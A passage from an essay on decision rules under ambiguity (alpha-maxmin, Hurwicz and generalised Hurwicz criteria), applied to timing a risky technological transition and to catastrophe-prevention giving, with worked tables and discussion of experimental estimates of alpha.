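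The case against treating alpha as a measure of evidence is easiest to see with two scenarios. In the first example, the world was either calm or exposed. Suppose the probability that it is calm lies in a range with midpoint c and width w, and let D be the gap between a date's success chances in the two scenarios. The lowest expected success chance is then w·D/2 below its value at c, and the highest is w·D/2 above it. The Hurwicz score is therefore

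H = (expected success chance at c) − (α − ½)·w·D.

Thin evidence already enters this formula through w. A planner who also raises alpha because the evidence is thin counts the same ignorance twice.

Setting alpha to one half amounts to assigning the probability that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. One might argue for this value on the grounds that a planner who is ignorant has no reason to give the worst case more weight than the best. The last term then disappears. With no evidence at all, the range runs from 0 to 1 and c is one half, so the planner acts as if the calm scenario had a probability of 50 percent and deploys after 20 years, which may be a sensible date.

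The moral argument is more persuasive, at least for some choices. Suppose a doctor can offer a treatment that cures half of all patients or a new one whose cure rate might be anything from 30 to 70 percent. At an alpha of 0.6, the new treatment is valued as if it cured 46 percent, so the doctor would accept a known cure rate as low as 46 percent to avoid the uncertainty, and patients might well want that. In the timing problem, however, no date has known odds. People who have not agreed to the transition risk have not agreed to the background hazard either, so the planner cannot use a duty of caution to decide whether to act sooner or later.

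A high alpha gives weight to the worst scenario, in which everyone may die together, but it doesn't give priority to the worst-off people. A planner concerned about people who would die of ordinary causes during a long wait has to count their deaths in the score, as Bostrom does, because changing alpha would not help them otherwise.

People who disagree about alpha could limit themselves to verdicts that hold at every alpha. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* studies a rule of this kind, which ranks one option above another only if both its worst and its best expected results are better. With the original three scenarios, the rule eliminates an immediate transition and year 80, leaving the planner to choose between years 10, 20 and 40. Once exact Doom is added, the worst cases tie and the rule eliminates none of the five dates. The result then depends on how the rule treats ties,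 which is a technical detail in most applications. If it allowed a tie on one of the two scores, year 10 would rank above every other date.

### What experiments measure

Experiments can show which alphas describe people's choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. Prices changed at random between rounds, and each subject was paid for one round chosen at random. Subjects who disliked unknown odds could avoid them by putting equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts, and one subject did so in nearly every round.

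If a subject considers every possible division of the two thirds, alpha-maxmin gives a weight of 2α/3 to the ambiguous account that would pay less and 2(1 − α)/3 to the one that would pay more. At an alpha of one half, both weights are one third and the rule matches ordinary expected utility. Dembo and colleagues looked for the alpha that best fitted each subject's choices, without assuming a particular utility curve. Most values fell between 0.45 and 0.6, and nearly all were below 0.65. The median was slightly above one half, which indicates mild caution. Pure pessimism and pure optimism fitted the choices worst.

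The estimates cluster around one half partly because Dembo and colleagues recorded the alpha closest to one half when several fitted a subject equally well. Alpha-maxmin explained the choices of 43 percent of subjects better than a model that treats all three accounts as equally likely, but the equal-likelihood model did better for 45 percent.

Even if we accept the measured range, it does not settle the transition date.

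| Added to the three original scenarios | α = 0.45 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 40 | year 40 |
| Exact Doom | year 10 | year 10 |
| Doom, slightly better late | year 10 | year 20 |
| Doom, slightly better early | now | now |

The choice of scenarios matters more here than the differences between subjects. There is also little reason to think that people would want a government to treat human survival as they treat a small sum of their own money, such as the few tokens a subject could lose by choosing badly in the experiment. Even if we could measure perfectly how cautious people are, we could not infer from that how cautious a planner ought to be.

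### Separating alpha from the set of priors

More fundamentally, the same choices can fit different alphas. Suppose a subject with an alpha of 0.6 considers every division of the two thirds between the two ambiguous accounts. This subject gives the lower-paying account a weight of 0.4 and the higher-paying one a weight of 0.27. A pure pessimist, with an alpha of 1, would use the same weights after concluding that each account's chance lay between 27 and 40 percent. No choice in the experiment could distinguish the two subjects. But in the timing problem with the late variant of Doom, a planner would choose year 20 with an alpha of 0.6 and year 80 with an alpha of 1.

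*A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi, 2005) gives the same kind of example for an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A pure pessimist who puts the chance of green between one sixth and one half ranks all bets exactly as does someone with an alpha of 0.75 who allows every possible proportion. Every alpha from 0.75 to 1 gives this ranking when combined with a suitable set of priors.

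In the formula for two scenarios, choices depend on alpha and the width w of the probability range only through the product (α − ½)·w, so a cautious planner with a narrow range can make the same choice as a less cautious planner with a wide one. For example, one planner might have an alpha of 0.7 and allow any probability from 0 to 100 percent for the calm scenario, while another has an alpha of 1 and puts that probability between 30 and 70 percent. The product is 0.2 for both, and both deploy after 15 years.

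Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, give the general condition. Take two alphas above one half, with α₁ no larger than α₂. Provided that the people value outcomes in the same way, they rank all options alike exactly when the first person's set consists of every combination

γν + (1 − γ)ν′, with γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1),

where ν and ν′ are any two priors in the second person's set. For alphas of 0.7 and 1, γ is 1.75, which stretches the range from 30–70 percent to 0–100. Choices can therefore reveal whether alpha is above or below one half, but often not its value.

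Alpha can be identified in one case that matters for the timing problem. If the set contains every mixture of three or more scenarios and alpha is not one half, no smaller set with a different alpha gives the same ranking, so an observer could work out alpha from a complete ranking of all possible options. In practice, an observer sees only a choice among a few dates, which is much less informative. For example, with a cap on exact Doom, a moderate alpha and a low cap led to the same date as a high alpha and a high cap.

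Frick and colleagues solve the problem by using both the ranking a person gives when forced to choose and the comparisons that the person considers uncontroversial. In their model, one option is uncontroversially better only if it has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. The uncontroversial comparisons reveal the set, and the forced choices then reveal alpha. In the example with two planners, year 20 is better than year 10 if the calm scenario has a probability above 28 percent. Year 20 is therefore uncontroversially better for the planner with the range of 30 to 70 percent, but not for the planner who excludes no probability, although that planner also chooses it when forced.

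The difference between them matters once evidence arrives. Frick and colleagues give an example with three possible states. One person has an alpha of 0.75 and puts the probability of the first state between one sixth and five sixths. The other is a pure pessimist who puts it between one third and two thirds. Each divides the remaining probability equally between the other two states. Both value a project that succeeds only in the first state as much as a known 33 percent chance of success. If they then learn that the third state is false and update every prior by Bayes' rule, the project's value rises to 44 percent for the first person and 50 percent for the second. Only the first would then give up the project for a known 47 percent chance of success.

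Two planners who agree on a date today may therefore disagree when they review it in ten years, even with the same evidence. Frick and colleagues' conditions for updating also allow alpha to change, so that a person can become more or less cautious after surprising news.

Researchers have also tried to derive the set from choices alone. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci treat a comparison as unambiguous if mixing both options with a third one never reverses it, and use those comparisons to find the set. *The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) proves that with finitely many states, as in a table of four scenarios, this approach allows only an alpha of 0 or 1. Some cases with infinitely many states allow intermediate values.

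Later work has found other foundations. Hill (2019), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, identifies alpha and the set separately in nearly all cases, using options whose result in each state can itself be ambiguous. Hartmann (2023), in *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences*, gives axioms for every alpha except one half. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility*, point out that many experiments conflict with the uncertainty aversion that Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed, and study an axiom that requires only a minimal degree of it. These results clarify what it means to have a particular alpha, but none implies that a planner should have one value rather than another.

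### Giving to prevent a catastrophe

The effect of alpha is easier to judge when only some of the options are ambiguous. Suppose a donor can fund either a health programme that certainly does one unit of good or a project that might prevent an existential catastrophe. A good future is worth 1,000 units, and the donor has no probabilities.

In one version, the project is sure to work but may be unnecessary. Funding it guarantees 1,000 units. The health programme yields 1 unit if a catastrophe was coming and 1,001 if it wasn't, so its Hurwicz score is 1,001 − 1,000α, and the donor funds the project at any alpha above 0.001. In another version, a catastrophe is certain without the project, but the project may fail. The health programme now yields 1 unit in either case, and the project scores 1,000·(1 − α), so the donor funds the project at any alpha below 0.999. More caution favours the project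 in the first version and the health programme in the second.

Almost every alpha favours the project in both versions, but only because a single gift might decide the future. Suppose, more realistically, that the gift raises the chance of a good future by between 0 and 0.2 percentage points. It is then worth between 0 and 2 units, and its score is 2·(1 − α). The donor prefers the health programme at any alpha above one half, including the experimental median, which is only just above it. Whether the gift averts a disaster or creates a great benefit makes no difference, because the score depends only on the range of expected values. A donor who thinks averting disasters is more urgent has to express that view in some other way.

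Alpha can also be a reason to divide a budget. Suppose two research programmes rely on opposing theories, so exactly one will succeed, and each has a chance of success between 20 and 80 percent. At an alpha of 0.75, funding either programme alone scores 35 percent. If the benefits are proportional to funding, dividing the money equally scores 50 percent, because it secures half the benefit whichever theory is true. The advantage disappears if both programmes could have their lowest chance at the same time. A society can divide its safety research this way, although it can't make half a transition.

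A delay is largely unnecessary in Easy and insufficient in Doom, the only two scenarios that count under the Hurwicz rule when both are in the set. Waiting does the most good in Slow progress, which lies between them.

### The scenarios in the middle

An extreme example shows how much the rule can overlook. Suppose there are five scenarios and two dates.

| Scenario | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
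| Doom | 0% | 0% |
| First intermediate scenario | 5% | 90% |
| Second intermediate scenario | 5% | 90% |
| Third intermediate scenario | 5% | 90% |
| Most favourable scenario | 96% | 95% |

The Hurwicz rule picks the early date at every alpha below 1. At an alpha of 0.9, for example, the early date scores 9.6 and the late date scores 9.5. The late date is 85 points better in three scenarios and only one point worse in another, but the rule gives those three scenarios no weight.

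Defenders of the rule can reply that the three intermediate scenarios might be a single possibility split into three. But if we merge them, the late date still scores 85 points more than the early date in the merged scenario and one point less in the most favourable one. A planner who assigned probabilities to the scenarios would prefer the early date only if they considered the most favourable scenario more than 85 times as likely as the merged one.

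### A weight for every rank

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* proposes a remedy that keeps the weighted average but includes every scenario. The planner lists a date's success chances from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, and gives the date the score

w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₙ·sₙ.

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The ordinary Hurwicz rule sets w₁ to α, wₙ to 1 − α and the others to zero. If every weight is positive, a date that dominates another always scores higher, which the ordinary rule doesn't guarantee.

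A cautious planner might weight four scenarios 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from worst to best. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| Weights and doom scenario | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1; exact Doom | 26.8 | 31.0 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 29.2 | year 40 |
| The same; Doom, slightly better late | 26.8 | 31.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 30.5 | year 40 |
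| 0.4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1; exact Doom | 29.8 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 31.7 | year 20 |

In the first row, Slow progress and Dangerous waiting have positive weight again, and the choice moves from the optimist's year 10 back to year 40. If the planner can choose any date, year 32 is best under these weights, as it is under leximin. Doom's value is zero at every date, so only the ratios of the other three weights affect the ranking.

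The second row shows an advantage over leximin, which switches to year 80 when the late variant replaces exact Doom. Under this rule, the extra 1.5 points in the doom scenario add only 0.6 after weighting, too little to offset the loss in Dangerous waiting. The rule behaves more like leximin as the weights fall more steeply. Year 40 ranks first with exact Doom and with either variant if each weight is between 2 and 14 times the next, but at 15 times the late variant moves the choice to year 80.

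That is a wide range, but the weights still need to be justified, and there are now three to choose instead of one. In the last row of the table, moving 0.05 of the weight from the second-worst scenario to the third-worst brings the transition forward by 20 years. None of the three interpretations of alpha determines how to divide the weight among the middle ranks.

The axioms in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* do not supply the weights either, and one of them, summation, is too strong. Under summation, if option a is as good as b, and a′ is as good as b′, then adding the results of a and a′ in each scenario gives an option as good as adding those of b and b′. Take four options, each certain to succeed in a different one of the four scenarios and to fail in the rest. Each is as good as a guaranteed chance w₄ of success. Added together, they give certain success in every scenario, so summation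 implies that 4w₄ = 1. By similar sums, the other weights must also be one quarter, which is the principle of insufficient reason again. The paper's proof adds only options that rank the scenarios in the same order, and if we limit the axiom to such options, unequal weights are possible.

The generalized rule also depends on how the planner divides the scenarios. Gustafsson's theorem implies that it must, because with positive weights the rule satisfies his other four conditions. Suppose the planner extends the same pattern of weights to five rows, in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1. Splitting Slow progress into two rows leaves the choice at year 40, but splitting Dangerous waiting moves it to year 20. A planner who wants the middle scenarios to count therefore has to defend the list of scenarios as well as the weights.
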